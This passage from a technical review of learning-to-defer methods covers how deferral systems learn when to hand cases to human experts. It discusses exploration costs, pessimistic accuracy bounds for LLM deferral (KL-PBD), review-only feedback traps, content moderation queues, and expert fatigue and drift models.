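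Adding the cause of the change to the policy's inputs partly solves this problem. If a radiologist becomes less accurate over a shift, and the system knows how long the radiologist has been working, a fixed policy can learn the effect of fatigue. The oracle in Montreuil and colleagues' bound adapts to context in this way. Changes with no recorded cause require a different method.

The simplest way to adapt is to give old outcomes less weight, or to discard them and start again when the system detects a change. Montreuil and colleagues used seven methods for comparison, including one that discounts old data and two that restart. The discounting method was the best of the seven on the Delhi stream but not on the other three. Both restarting methods did worse on all four streams than a plain method that shared one model across experts and kept all past data at full weight. Discounting or discarding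 old data loses information that is hard to collect with selected-action feedback, so it is worthwhile only if the change is large enough. A system can also model how each expert's skill changes over time and estimate its current level.

Exploration that fades over time is also a poor fit for drift. In the Reuters test, the share of randomized cases starts at one half and falls to about 3% by the end, and it would be 1% after a million cases. If an unused expert improves late in the stream, the system will take much longer to detect the change than it would have at the start. Fading exploration makes sense when the answer is fixed, because a system that has found it should stop experimenting.

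### What exploration costs and how to limit it

The Reuters schedule randomizes the choice on case $t$ with probability $\min\{1/2,\,10/\sqrt{t}\}$, or about 6,100 times over 100,000 texts. With all three experts available, four of the seven options are topic labels, so about 3,500 texts would get a random label, and about 2,600 of those labels would be wrong. Both numbers would be higher with fewer experts available. As explained above, the wrong labels would produce no updates, so most of the harm from randomizing would not help the system learn.

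Random exploration may be tolerable for sorting news, but in breast screening it would mean clearing or recalling some women at random, which no hospital could accept. A small exploration rate would not solve the problem, because the objection is to giving any patient an answer that nobody believes.

The most practical response is to explore only by deferring more. The system sends an expert some cases that the model would otherwise have kept, and it never issues a label other than the model's best answer. The classifier stays fixed, or learns separately from labeled data. The bonus in Montreuil and colleagues' method works this way, because it can only add consultations. Suppose the model is right on 95% of the cases it keeps and the expert would be right on 90% of them. A thousand extra deferrals would then cause about 50 additional errors and require a thousand consultations, whereas a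 thousand random labels among four classes would cause about 700 additional errors. With three experts and 10% exploration, each expert receives 3.3% of the kept cases, so the weight on an outcome is 30. It would be 70 if exploration also covered the four labels.

Extra deferrals can also be more informative than random labels. Suppose the system records the expert's answer and whether it was correct. If the expert was right, that answer is the true label and can be compared with the model's prediction. If the expert was wrong and the model gave the same answer, the model was wrong too. The model's result stays unknown only when the expert was wrong, the model disagreed with the expert, and there are more than two classes. The system can therefore monitor the model on deferred cases without acting on its answers, which is close to the full-information setting of Reid and colleagues. This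 works for classification, where the true label is the same whoever answers, but not for lending or pricing decisions, where the outcome depends on the action.

The proof by Dang and colleagues requires the system to choose every available option, including every label, with at least a minimum probability on each case. A system that never issues random labels does not meet this requirement, so the proven bound does not apply to the version a hospital could actually run. Such a system also cannot learn the classes from scratch by trial and error, though this may not matter much because most deployed systems start with a trained model.

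Extra deferrals also compete for the experts' time with the cases that most need review. An operator can reserve a fixed part of the budget for them so that the system can keep detecting changes. Suppose the model keeps 100,000 cases a year and the system sends a random 1% of them to a single expert whose accuracy on such cases had been 90%. If the expert's accuracy rises to 95%, the system needs about 144 reviewed cases before the difference is two standard errors. Collecting them takes between seven and eight weeks at 1%, but more than a year at 0.1%.

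## Learning when only reviewed cases are labeled

Under review-only feedback, the system learns nothing from the cases that the model keeps. If it overestimates how well the model handles some kind of case, it stops sending those cases for review and so never gets the labels that would correct the mistake. Underestimating the model does less lasting harm, because the system keeps deferring those cases and the reviews gradually raise the estimate. Under selected-action feedback, by contrast, the lasting mistakes are underestimates of an option.

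Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a review carries a loss of 0.25, the expert is always right and there is no queue. The system should then defer any kind of case on which the model is right less than 75% of the time. On one kind, the model is right 60% of the time, so the average loss is 0.40 for keeping a case and 0.25 for deferring it. A system that estimates the model's accuracy from the plain average of its reviews has to defer the first case to get a label. With probability 0.6 the model's first answer is right, so the average is 100% and the system keeps every later case of this kind. Its average loss on each of them is 0.15 higher than if it deferred, and it can't correct its estimate because kept cases are not labeled. Even if the first answer is wrong, a later run of right answers can raise the average to 75%, which brings the total probability that the system wrongly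 stops deferring to about 73%.

### Requiring strong evidence before trusting the model

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* avoids the trap by deliberately underestimating the model's accuracy. Its algorithm, KL-PBD (Kullback-Leibler pessimistic Bellman deferral), leaves the large language model (LLM) unchanged and learns only how accurate it is at each confidence level. In the paper's tests, the LLM answers each question 20 times. The system takes the most common answer, and the confidence level is the number of times that answer came up. This gives 21 levels, including one for questions on which the LLM produced no readable answer.

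1. It adds the labels that have arrived from the expert since the last case. A deferred case that is still in the queue does not count yet.
2. For each level, it computes a lower confidence bound on the LLM's accuracy.
3. It works out what one more case in the queue would cost, treating the lower bounds as the true accuracies. This is the review fee plus the expected increase in all later costs, which the system finds by calculating backwards from the end of the stream.
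4. It turns this cost into an accuracy threshold, by dividing it by the cost of an error and subtracting the result from one.
5. It defers the case if the lower bound for the case's level is below the threshold. If the queue is full, it has to keep the case.

If the expert has reviewed $N_j$ cases at level $j$ and found the LLM right on a share $\hat h_j$ of them, the lower bound is the smallest $q\le\hat h_j$ that satisfies

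$$N_j\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h_j,q)\le \log T+\log\log T,\qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,q)=a\log\frac{a}{q}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

The function kl measures how poorly a true accuracy of $q$ would fit an observed share of $a$, so the bound is the lowest accuracy still consistent with the reviews. With no reviews, the bound is zero and the system defers if the queue has room.

In the example above with 100,000 cases, the right-hand side is about 14. After ten correct reviews in a row the lower bound is still only 25%, and it takes 49 to reach 75%. One wrong answer raises the requirement to 63 reviews. A model that is right 60% of the time has about one chance in 74 billion of getting 49 in a row right. The drawback is that the system also reviews good answers for longer than necessary. If the model is right on 90% of some kind of case, the system needs about 190 reviews before it lets the model keep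 those cases. Each review costs 0.15 more than keeping the case would have, for a total of about 29. The trap can cost up to 15,000 if all 100,000 cases are of the bad kind.

Deferring is less worthwhile when questions have to queue for the expert. In each round of the paper's tests, one question arrives, the expert finishes one with probability 0.35, and each waiting question adds a penalty of 0.03. The expected wait adds at least 0.056 to the review fee of 0.25, so the deferral threshold is never above 69%, and it falls as the queue grows. A system that is pessimistic about the LLM also overestimates how much it will need the expert later, so it may keep a case that the best policy would defer. This was the main difficulty in proving the regret bounds.

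Those bounds measure regret against a policy that is given the LLM's accuracy at every level and faces the same queue. If each level's accuracy is either exactly at the threshold or at least $\gamma$ away from it, the regret over $K$ levels is $O(K\log T/\gamma)$. The number of reviews needed to establish that a level is above the threshold grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold, and each unnecessary review adds regret proportional to that distance, so the total grows with the inverse of the distance. When a level is too close to the threshold to tell which side it is on, a wrong choice adds very little regret per case. Regret is therefore greatest at an intermediate distance, where it grows with the square root of the number of cases at that level. Spreading $T$ cases evenly over $K$ levels then gives a worst-case regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

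Both rates are close to the best possible. For any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ whatever the accuracies are, the regret must eventually be at least

$$c_e\log T\sum_{j:\,h_j>\bar\tau}\frac{h_j-\bar\tau}{\mathrm{kl}(h_j,\bar\tau)}$$

where $c_e$ is the cost of an error, $h_j$ the true accuracy at level $j$, and $\bar\tau$ the best policy's threshold when the queue is empty and the end of the stream is far off. For the 90% level in the example this is about 24, so KL-PBD's 29 leaves little room for improvement. The paper also proves that every algorithm has a regret proportional to at least $\sqrt{KT}$ for some set of accuracies, provided that waiting has a cost or the expert answers at once.

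### Tests on language models

The tests used small Qwen LLMs on school mathematics questions from GSM8K, competition mathematics questions from NuminaMath and medical exam questions from MedMCQA. Each simulated stream had 100,000 randomly drawn questions, and the answer key served as the expert. Two of the alternatives to KL-PBD are especially informative. One treats the share of answers that agree as a calibrated probability of being right, and the other uses plain averages of the reviews. A variant, KL-PBD+, requires less evidence before it relies on a level. The table gives the average regret over 100 runs.

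| LLM and data | Score taken as calibrated | Plain averages | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Recovered share of KL-PBD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 256 | 426 | 100 | 35 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 232 | 1,057 | 424 | 108 | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 2,579 | 2,237 | 100 | 40 | 98% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 146 | 1,468 | 288 | 94 | 36% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 529 | 1,264 | 452 | 159 | 70% |
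| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 1,501 | 2,443 | 106 | 75 | 95% |

The last column is this report's estimate, based on the paper's results. It uses the policy that treats the score as calibrated in place of the frozen policy, because neither learns about accuracy, and the best policy with known accuracies in place of the refit. How much KL-PBD+ recovers depends mainly on how wrong the initial assumption of calibration was. On the two mathematics datasets, the score is informative and trusting it is a reasonable strategy. Trusting it beats the original KL-PBD in two of the four cases, where KL-PBD's recovered share would be −83% and −97%. On MedMCQA, the score is a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger LLM was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Trusting the score there led to 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+. The two regret theorems are about KL-PBD,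 so KL-PBD+, which did best in practice, has less theoretical support.

The policy with plain averages fell into the trap. Its regret grew roughly tenfold when the stream became ten times longer, while the regret of KL-PBD and KL-PBD+ grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4. Its results also varied widely between runs. With the smallest LLM on NuminaMath, it deferred between 15% and 31% of questions, and its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. In all nine combinations of LLM and dataset, runs that deferred less tended to have more regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. Some lucky runs had less regret than KL-PBD+ has on average, but an operator who saw only the labels from reviews would struggle to tell a lucky run from a trapped one.

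Two bandit algorithms that ignored the queue also did much worse when the expert finished a question in only 20% of rounds. Their queue was full in 41% to 56% of rounds, and their regret was more than 200 times that of KL-PBD+.

### What happens when the accuracies change

These results assume that the expert is always right and that the LLM's accuracy at each level is unknown but fixed. The tests draw cases at random from a fixed dataset, so that accuracy doesn't drift. They therefore show how well the system corrects a wrong starting belief, but not how well it adapts to drift.

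Under drift, KL-PBD can get stuck in the same way as the plain-average policy, only later. In the example without a queue, if the model is right on 90% of cases at first, the system reviews about 190 cases and then keeps all the rest. If the model's accuracy falls to 60% halfway through the 100,000 cases, the system receives no labels that would reveal the drop, and it loses 0.15 on each of the remaining 50,000 cases, or 7,500 in total. KL-PBD+ is partly protected because it requires more evidence as more cases arrive at a level, so it occasionally reviews another case. But these reviews soon become rare. By the time it has seen 140,000 cases of this kind, it will have reviewed about 100 of them, and the next review will be some 30,000 cases away.

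The obvious remedy is to discard old reviews. This works well with a pessimistic rule, because the lower bound falls as reviews expire, and the system then starts deferring again. The reviews have to expire by age, because a system that keeps the latest 200 reviews will keep them forever once it stops deferring.

If reviews expire after 10,000 cases, the system in the example has to collect its 190 reviews about ten times, which raises the loss from reviewing from 29 to 290. But it detects the fall in accuracy after at most about 10,000 cases and loses no more than 1,500. Forgetting would therefore reduce the expected loss if the probability of such a fall were above roughly 4%. Forgetting also helps when the model improves. After 5,000 reviews at 60% accuracy, a system that keeps every review needs another 5,000 at 90% before the average reaches 75%. But the loss from reviewing rises with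 the number of levels, and a level that receives only 100 cases in each 10,000 can never collect enough reviews for the system to rely on the model there.

These figures are only a rough guide, and there seem to be few direct tests of forgetting under review-only feedback. Results from other bandit problems suggest that methods can easily forget too much. *PEARL* (2026) tested methods on users whose preferences changed partway through. The best of three sliding windows, which kept the last 1,000 observations, earned an average reward of 0.560, barely more than the 0.542 from random choice. A simpler neural method, which PEARL builds on, beat that window by 5.6 points. Gradual discounting matched the simpler method at a factor of 0.999 per step but forgot too much at 0.99. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025), which studies options that improve with use,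 concludes that the best window length depends on the problem, so an operator who does not know how fast the model will decline has no safe default setting.

### Other ways to obtain reviews

Learning from one-sided feedback was studied before learning to defer. It is usually called apple tasting, after a sorter who must bite into an apple to learn whether it is good. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) traces the online version to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000. More recent work bounds the regret by about $\sqrt{LT\log T}$, where $L$ measures the complexity of the set of rules the learner considers. KL-PBD obtains its reviews through pessimism, but there are several other ways to obtain them.

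In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) send a random share $p$ of cases for review. Their system starts with a finite list of candidate rules, each of which either answers a case or abstains. When a random review reveals a label, the system permanently removes every rule that would have answered wrongly. On other cases, it abstains only if all the remaining rules abstain, and otherwise gives an answer from one of them. A rule that is wrong about some kind of case makes about $1/p$ mistakes before a random review catches it, or 100 mistakes if $p$ is 1%. Over $T$ cases, the system makes at most about $pT$ extra reviews, or 1,000 in 100,000 cases at the same $p$. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this trade-off, because the number of mistakes multiplied by the number of extra reviews must be at least proportional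 to $T$.

This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each case in response to the system's earlier decisions, so it covers changes that would defeat KL-PBD. The system never phases out random reviews, so it keeps checking the kinds of case that it answers itself. But the guarantee compares the system with the candidate rule that abstains least among those that make no mistakes in the whole stream. If every kind of case becomes unreliable at some point, only the rule that always abstains meets this standard. The system also cannot restore a removed rule when conditions improve, so coverage tends to shrink after each change.

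The experiments used images and gas-sensor readings. All 600 candidate rules made mistakes, so Gangrade and colleagues removed a rule only when its errors exceeded a small allowance. The system's trade-off between mistakes and abstentions came close to the best that the same rules could achieve with full labels. The researchers still call random exploration "somewhat unsatisfying" and expect that basing the choice to review on the case itself would work better.

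In *Online Decision Mediation*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) do choose according to the case. In their setting, a fallible human such as a junior doctor first proposes a decision. The system can accept it, replace it with the model's answer, or ask a senior expert, who is right by definition. The system learns the correct decision only if it asks the expert. Ordinary bandit exploration works badly here because most of the options it tries give it no feedback. Optimism about the human's and the model's answers makes this worse because it leads the system to ask the expert less often.

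The UMPIRE method lowers the penalty it assigns to asking the expert when the model would learn a lot from the answer. It estimates this by comparing predictions from several plausible versions of the model. If every version gives a patient a 50% chance of dementia, the case is inherently uncertain and the model would learn little from a label, so UMPIRE leaves the penalty unchanged. If half the versions put the chance near 100% and the other half near 0%, the average is still 50%, but one label would show which half is wrong, so UMPIRE lowers the penalty.

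Jarrett and colleagues tested this on six datasets with simulated human errors, and UMPIRE had the lowest regret on each. For early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, it wrongly accepted 90 human decisions in 2,000 cases. A method that asked the expert equally often but at random times wrongly accepted 128, so the advantage came from asking about the right cases. UMPIRE allows the human's skill to change during use but assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays fixed. As its versions of the model come to agree, the discount disappears and the system behaves like the greedy policy, which leaves it as exposed to drift as KL-PBD. Jarrett and colleagues suggest keeping a small random chance of asking the expert.

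A third approach comes from content moderation, where human attention is scarce. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a platform that must decide whether to keep each post, whether to send it for review, and which waiting post reviewers should see next. A harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up, so earlier reviews prevent more harm. If the platform knew how harmful each type of post tends to be, it could send a post for review whenever the expected loss from deciding without a human exceeded a measure of congestion, the number of similar posts already waiting.

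The platform has to learn these tendencies from the reviews, and Lykouris and Weng show that optimism alone is not enough. Suppose nearly all posts of a new type are harmful, but the platform keeps them by default. Reviewing one prevents the harm from that post, and its label also helps correct the default for later posts of the type. An optimistic rule weighs only the benefit for the current post against the queue, so it can leave a bad default in place for a long time when reviewers are busy. Their algorithm therefore prioritizes posts from types whose default is in doubt, but only one at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. They prove that the loss from learning per period shrinks towards zero as $1/\sqrt T$, while some loss from congestion remains. This result holds however the mix of posts and the number of reviewers change, as long as the harmfulness of each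 type stays the same.

Delayed labels are harder to handle in deferral systems than in most of the theory. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) proves a bound for apple tasting with late labels, in which the delay adds a term that does not grow with $T$. That result takes the length of the delay as given and leaves changing conditions to future work. In a deferral system, however, each extra deferral lengthens the delay, so a system that defers more when it suspects a change waits longest for labels when it needs them most. KL-PBD limits the delay by capping the queue. The cap in the tests was eight questions, so at most eight labels could be outstanding.

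### Training on reviewed cases

KL-PBD uses reviews only to estimate accuracy within a confidence level. Since all cases at a level have the same chance of review at any moment, the reviewed cases are representative of that level as long as the stream is stable. An operator who retrains the model on the same reviews is using an unrepresentative sample of the stream, because most of the reviews come from levels where the model's confidence was low.

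Suppose the model keeps 80% of cases and is right on 95% of them, and would be right on 60% of the cases it defers. Retraining on the deferred cases raises the 60% to 70% but lowers the 95% to 92%. The model's accuracy over all cases falls from 88.0% to 87.6%, and it loses three points on the cases it keeps, where its answers are used. Reviews cover only the deferred cases, so they show the ten-point gain but not these losses.

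How well an operator can correct for missing labels depends on why reviewed cases differ from unreviewed ones. If the deferral rule uses only recorded inputs, reviewed cases represent all cases with the same inputs, so the problem is limited to inputs that the system never defers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail in this situation, even without a hidden factor. Importance weighting, for example, fails as it does when logged human decisions never vary. For these inputs, the model can only extrapolate from other cases, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that this usually requires strong assumptions about the shape of the relation between inputs and outcomes.

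Bias is harder to correct when hidden factors affect which cases are labeled. Suppose a platform also lets users report posts, and 10% of the posts with certain recorded features are harmful. If users report 60% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest, 57% of the reported posts are harmful. A model trained on the reported posts will predict that posts with these features are more likely than not to be harmful, and, as with the loan officers' decisions, weighting by the recorded features cannot correct this. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls such labels missing not at random. Labeling a random audit sample avoids both problems, because neither the recorded inputs nor hidden factors then affect which cases receive a label.

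### Agreement with the expert and accuracy

All the methods above treat the expert's answer as the truth. Real platforms do much the same. For example, Meta said in 2022 that it uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology (quoted in Lykouris and Weng). If the expert can make mistakes, the system measures how often the model agrees with the expert, which can be quite different from how often the model is right.

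With two classes and independent errors, a model with accuracy $a$ and an expert with accuracy $e$ agree on a share $ae+(1-a)(1-e)$ of cases. A model that is right 90% of the time agrees with an expert who is right 80% of the time on only 74% of cases. In the running example the threshold is 75%, so KL-PBD would defer these cases indefinitely. Each deferral would have an expected loss of 0.45 (0.25 for the review and 0.20 for the expert's errors), compared with 0.10 if the model kept the case.

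This mistake always goes in the same direction. With a review cost of $c$, the system should defer if $e-a>c$. A system that takes the expert's answer as the truth defers if the rate of disagreement exceeds $c$, and

$$\Pr(\text{disagree})-(e-a)=2\Pr(\text{model right, expert wrong})+\Pr(\text{both wrong, different answers})$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so with enough reviews such a system may defer too much but never too little. Deferring too much wastes money and the expert's time, but it does not lead back into the trap.

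Monitoring a model by its agreement with the expert can overestimate or underestimate its accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 60 of 100 cases, and the expert repeats 20 of the model's 40 mistakes but is right on everything else. They agree on 80 cases, so the model seems to be 80% accurate when it is only 60% accurate. Training on the expert's answers makes overestimates more likely, because the model also learns the expert's mistakes. Agreement then rises and the system defers less, but accuracy may not have improved.

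Outcomes from outside the review process would help, but they too can be available only for selected cases. In the child welfare example from *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, an investigation has an outcome only if a call worker decided that the call deserved investigation, and the recorded outcome does not always match what the agency wants to know. The paper's method combines outcomes with experts' decisions where the experts are consistent. This fills some of the gaps, but it depends on consistent experts being right.

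Using the expert's answers as labels also hides changes in the expert. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the expert's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. Their rate of agreement falls from 86% to 74%, which looks in the records like a decline in the model. A system that still reviews some of these cases would then defer more of them to the expert, who has become less reliable.

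## Adapting to experts who change and experts who are new

To detect that an expert has changed, a system has to find out which of the expert's answers were right, for example from a biopsy, a later outcome or a second reader. An expert with a long record may improve or decline, which gradually makes the record out of date, so the system has to determine how much to rely on old answers. A new expert has no record, so the system has to learn as much as possible from a few answers.

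### The evidence for fatigue

There is fairly good evidence that people perform worse as a working day goes on, but most of it does not measure how one person's accuracy changes, which is what a deferral rule needs. Mou and colleagues cite a test by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020), in which 197 radiologists read mammograms with a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also cite Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021), who compared 117,402 preliminary reports by radiology residents with the final versions reviewed by senior staff. The two versions became less alike over the day, with a partial recovery around midday that was weaker towards the end of the week. However, both studies report averages over many people, and the second measures similarity between reports rather than diagnostic accuracy.

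To study individuals, Mou and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten classes. The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average. For 18 of them, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session, and nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks. Large drops therefore occurred even on an easy, fairly short task, but in fewer than 1% of workers. Experts can also change for reasons other than tiredness. For example, they may call cases positive more readily when positives become more common.

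Drift matters for deferral only if it changes whether the model or the expert is more accurate. Suppose the model is right on 85% of cases of a certain type and deferring costs nothing. If the expert's accuracy on these cases declines from 98% to 90% over the day, the expert should still receive all of them, so a frozen policy still assigns them correctly. If it declines to 80%, the policy should start assigning them to the model once the expert's accuracy falls below 85%.

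### Following a known expert through a session

EDA-L2D (expert-drift-adapted learning to defer), the method of Mou and colleagues, gives the deferral rule a memory. It uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, called its state. At case $t$ the state is

$$z_t=\psi(z_{t-1},\,f_t,\,\hat m_{t-1})$$

where $f_t$ describes the current case and $\hat m_{t-1}$ is 1 if the expert's last known answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The system computes the deferral score from $z_t$ and defers if this score is at least as high as the best class score. The training loss is Mozannar and Sontag's, summed over the sequence. During training, the network learns after every case whether the expert was right. In use it learns this only for deferred cases. Its weights then stay fixed, so it adapts only through its state.

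The network can learn in training that the expert's accuracy tends to fall after, say, the thirtieth image, and it can also react to the mistakes it observes. A simpler version has a separate deferral output for each position in the session, so it uses the pattern learned in training but doesn't react to observed mistakes.

For the main test, Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 drifting annotators. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004's accuracy fell to about 15% around images 100 to 120 and then recovered. Annotator 54 declined more gently in the second half. The researchers condensed each accuracy curve to 50 steps and simulated an expert who follows it, so the expert's chance of being right depends only on the step. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in percent.

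| Deferral rule | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No awareness of time | 90.38 | 91.51 | 93.93 |
| Timetable | 93.83 | 93.52 | 94.86 |
| Network with feedback | 93.70 | 93.66 | 94.84 |
| Network, feedback every 10 steps | 93.49 | 93.64 | 94.84 |
| Network without feedback | 93.34 | 93.62 | 94.80 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the pattern learned beforehand. For annotator 454, withholding feedback reduced the gain by 0.36 points, or about a tenth. Even this difference is uncertain, because its standard error over five training runs was 0.21. For the other two annotators, feedback added less than 0.05 points. The timetable, which never receives feedback, did about as well as the network. A recovered share would mean little here, because the expert drifts in the test exactly as in training, so nothing has changed since deployment.

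Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' 200 real answers in order, a useful check on the simulated mistakes because real ones cluster on difficult images. The network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the rule that ignores time, though the last gain could be due to chance. These results suggest that the network's advantage doesn't depend on simulated mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle drift. The accuracy curves came from the same 200 answers, so the network had learned in advance when annotator 1004's lapse would come. That lapse probably would not recur at the same point in another session.

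Training also used far more answers than a person could give. The researchers simulated new answers for about 45,000 images on each of 200 passes, for a total of about nine million answers per annotator. An operator could simulate a real radiologist in the same way, but only after measuring that radiologist's accuracy over enough shifts to tell a daily pattern from one bad afternoon.

### When the expert departs from the pattern

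Feedback should matter more when the expert behaves unexpectedly. To test this, Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated expert's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points for five consecutive steps, without retraining anything. At the largest drop, feedback added 0.58 points for annotator 454, compared with 0.37 on the same steps without a drop. The gain rose from 0.03 to 0.39 for annotator 1004 and from 0.05 to 0.20 for annotator 54.

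These gains are small partly because such a brief drop leaves little evidence. Over five cases, a 15-point drop causes 0.75 extra mistakes on average, and the system can observe them only in the cases it defers. More surprisingly, the timetable did at least as well as the network during the drop. It stayed 2.80, 1.38 and 0.15 points ahead of the rule without awareness of time, compared with 2.43, 0.74 and 0.15 for the network with feedback. One possible reason is that every training sequence for a given annotator followed the same curve, so training did little to make the network rely on feedback. Training on many different curves might make it more responsive, but Mou and colleagues did not try this.

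The network was also less robust in sessions that ran ten steps longer than those in training. For annotators 1004 and 54, it sometimes did worse than the rule that does not account for time, by up to 1.58 points. The timetable reused its last output for the extra steps and outperformed that rule in every test.

Late feedback did more harm than wrong or missing feedback. When outcomes for annotator 454 arrived only every ten steps, the contribution of feedback fell from 0.36 to 0.15 points. It fell only to 0.27 when 30% of the outcomes were wrong. The network can average over occasional errors, but old outcomes show how the expert performed in the past.

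Once the system has started to defer less to an expert, it can be slow to notice that the expert has recovered, as can any method that learns only about the option it chose. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check for recovery. They also warn that employers could use a running record of an expert's mistakes to monitor staff, and recommend using such records only for deferral decisions.

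### Tests on X-rays and tweets

The medical test used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy followed the pattern found by Vosshenrich and colleagues. Averaged over 14 findings, the area under the curve rose from 0.792 without time information to 0.836 with the network and 0.837 with the timetable. For a pattern taken from emergency-department residents, it rose from 0.774 to 0.806 and 0.807, respectively. These systems used a separate model for each weekday. A single network covering the whole week did slightly worse, at 0.830 for the radiologist pattern and 0.795 for the resident pattern.

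The drift in this test was much larger than any the researchers had evidence for. Mou and colleagues first scaled the pattern to run from 0.695 to 0.885, the range of balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) among three radiologists on five findings. The lowest value was for lung consolidation and the highest for fluid around the lungs, so the range probably reflects how hard each finding is more than how tired the radiologists were. Even drift over this whole range was too small to change the deferral decisions. The researchers therefore doubled the differences between days and multiplied the swings within each day by six, or by three for the emergency department. The resulting simulated radiologist was right on all cases at some times and on only half at others. They describe this as a stress test, and the need for such large swings suggests that ordinary fatigue among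 radiologists may be too mild for a deferral rule to exploit.

In a further test, the task was to classify 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Mou and colleagues had no record of an annotator's accuracy over time, so they invented three curves. In one, the expert's accuracy fell from 100% to 55% within ten tweets. In the others, the expert warmed up and then tired, or improved with practice. A real moderator is unlikely to change this much in ten tweets, but the researchers wanted each curve to cross the model's own accuracy of about 88%, since otherwise tracking the expert's accuracy would bring little benefit. The network raised the system's accuracy by about 1.3 points on the two curves with a decline and by 0.9 points on the practice curve.

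### Fatigue that depends on workload

The time of day is only a rough guide to tiredness. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang and colleagues instead make the expert's accuracy depend on how much work the expert has already done. As Mou and colleagues describe the model, accuracy rises at first as the person settles in, and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

$$p(u)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{K(u-\bar u)}}$$

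Here $u$ is the work done so far as a share of a full load, $\bar u$ is the point where half of the decline has occurred, and $K$ sets how sudden the decline is. Mou and colleagues borrowed this curve for the tweets, with a peak accuracy of 99%, a floor of 60%, $\bar u=0.55$ and $K=12$. If a full load is 100 cases, the expert's accuracy is 97% after 30 cases, 80% after 55 and 62% after 80.

If workload causes the fatigue, each deferral makes later deferrals less valuable. This expert is more accurate than an 88% accurate model for roughly the first 47 cases. A system that deferred the first 47 cases to arrive would have only a tired expert for any harder cases that came later. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the policy with constrained reinforcement learning, a method that chooses actions for their long-run effect, and limit how many cases the policy may defer. A timetable cannot account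 for the effect of deferrals on fatigue, because it fixes when the decline happens whatever the system decides.

The workload model is limited by its curve's fixed shape. Once the curve starts to fall, it never rises again, so the model can't represent a recovery after lunch or a lapse like annotator 1004's. EDA-L2D can learn a curve of any shape, but it needs much more data.

### Learning about one expert from another

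EDA-L2D follows a single expert. When there are several, consulting one may also provide information about the others. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in L2D-SLDS, a method for numerical forecasts. The true outcome always becomes known, but the system receives an expert's forecast only if it pays for it. The system also has an archive from before deployment, with the forecasts of all the experts who were available on each date.

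From the archive, the system learns a model of how the experts move together and apart. The model describes how far expert $k$'s forecast lies from a simple reference forecast, such as one based on the last observed value:

$$d_{t,k}=\psi_t^\top(\Gamma_k\,g_t+u_{t,k})+\text{noise}$$

The vector $\psi_t$ holds features of the situation. The shared state $g_t$ affects the outcome and all the experts, and $\Gamma_k$ determines how much it affects expert $k$. The private state $u_{t,k}$ affects only expert $k$. A hidden regime, such as normal demand or a surge, determines how the states evolve and how noisy the forecasts are. The regime can switch at any time.

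Within a regime, the system updates its beliefs with the usual formulas for correlated normal variables. If it consults expert $k$, its expectation $\mu_\ell$ and variance $\sigma_{\ell\ell}$ for another expert $\ell$ become

$$\mu_\ell^{+}=\mu_\ell+\frac{\sigma_{\ell k}}{\sigma_{kk}}(d_k-\mu_k),\qquad \sigma_{\ell\ell}^{+}=\sigma_{\ell\ell}-\frac{\sigma_{\ell k}^2}{\sigma_{kk}}$$

Suppose the system predicts that two forecasters will each forecast 20 degrees, with variances of 4 and a covariance of 3. It consults one, who forecasts 22. The system now predicts that the other will forecast 20 + (3/4) × 2 = 21.5 degrees, and the variance of that prediction falls from 4 to 4 − 9/4 = 1.75. The other forecast for today no longer matters, but the same update also changes the system's estimates of the shared and private states, which persist, so its predictions for tomorrow improve as well. An absent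 expert's private state also stays in the model, so the system can use it when that expert returns.

The system then picks the option with the lowest expected squared error plus fee. For a forecast $H$ and an outcome $Y$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}(H-Y)^2=(\mathbb{E}H-\mathbb{E}Y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(H)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y)$$

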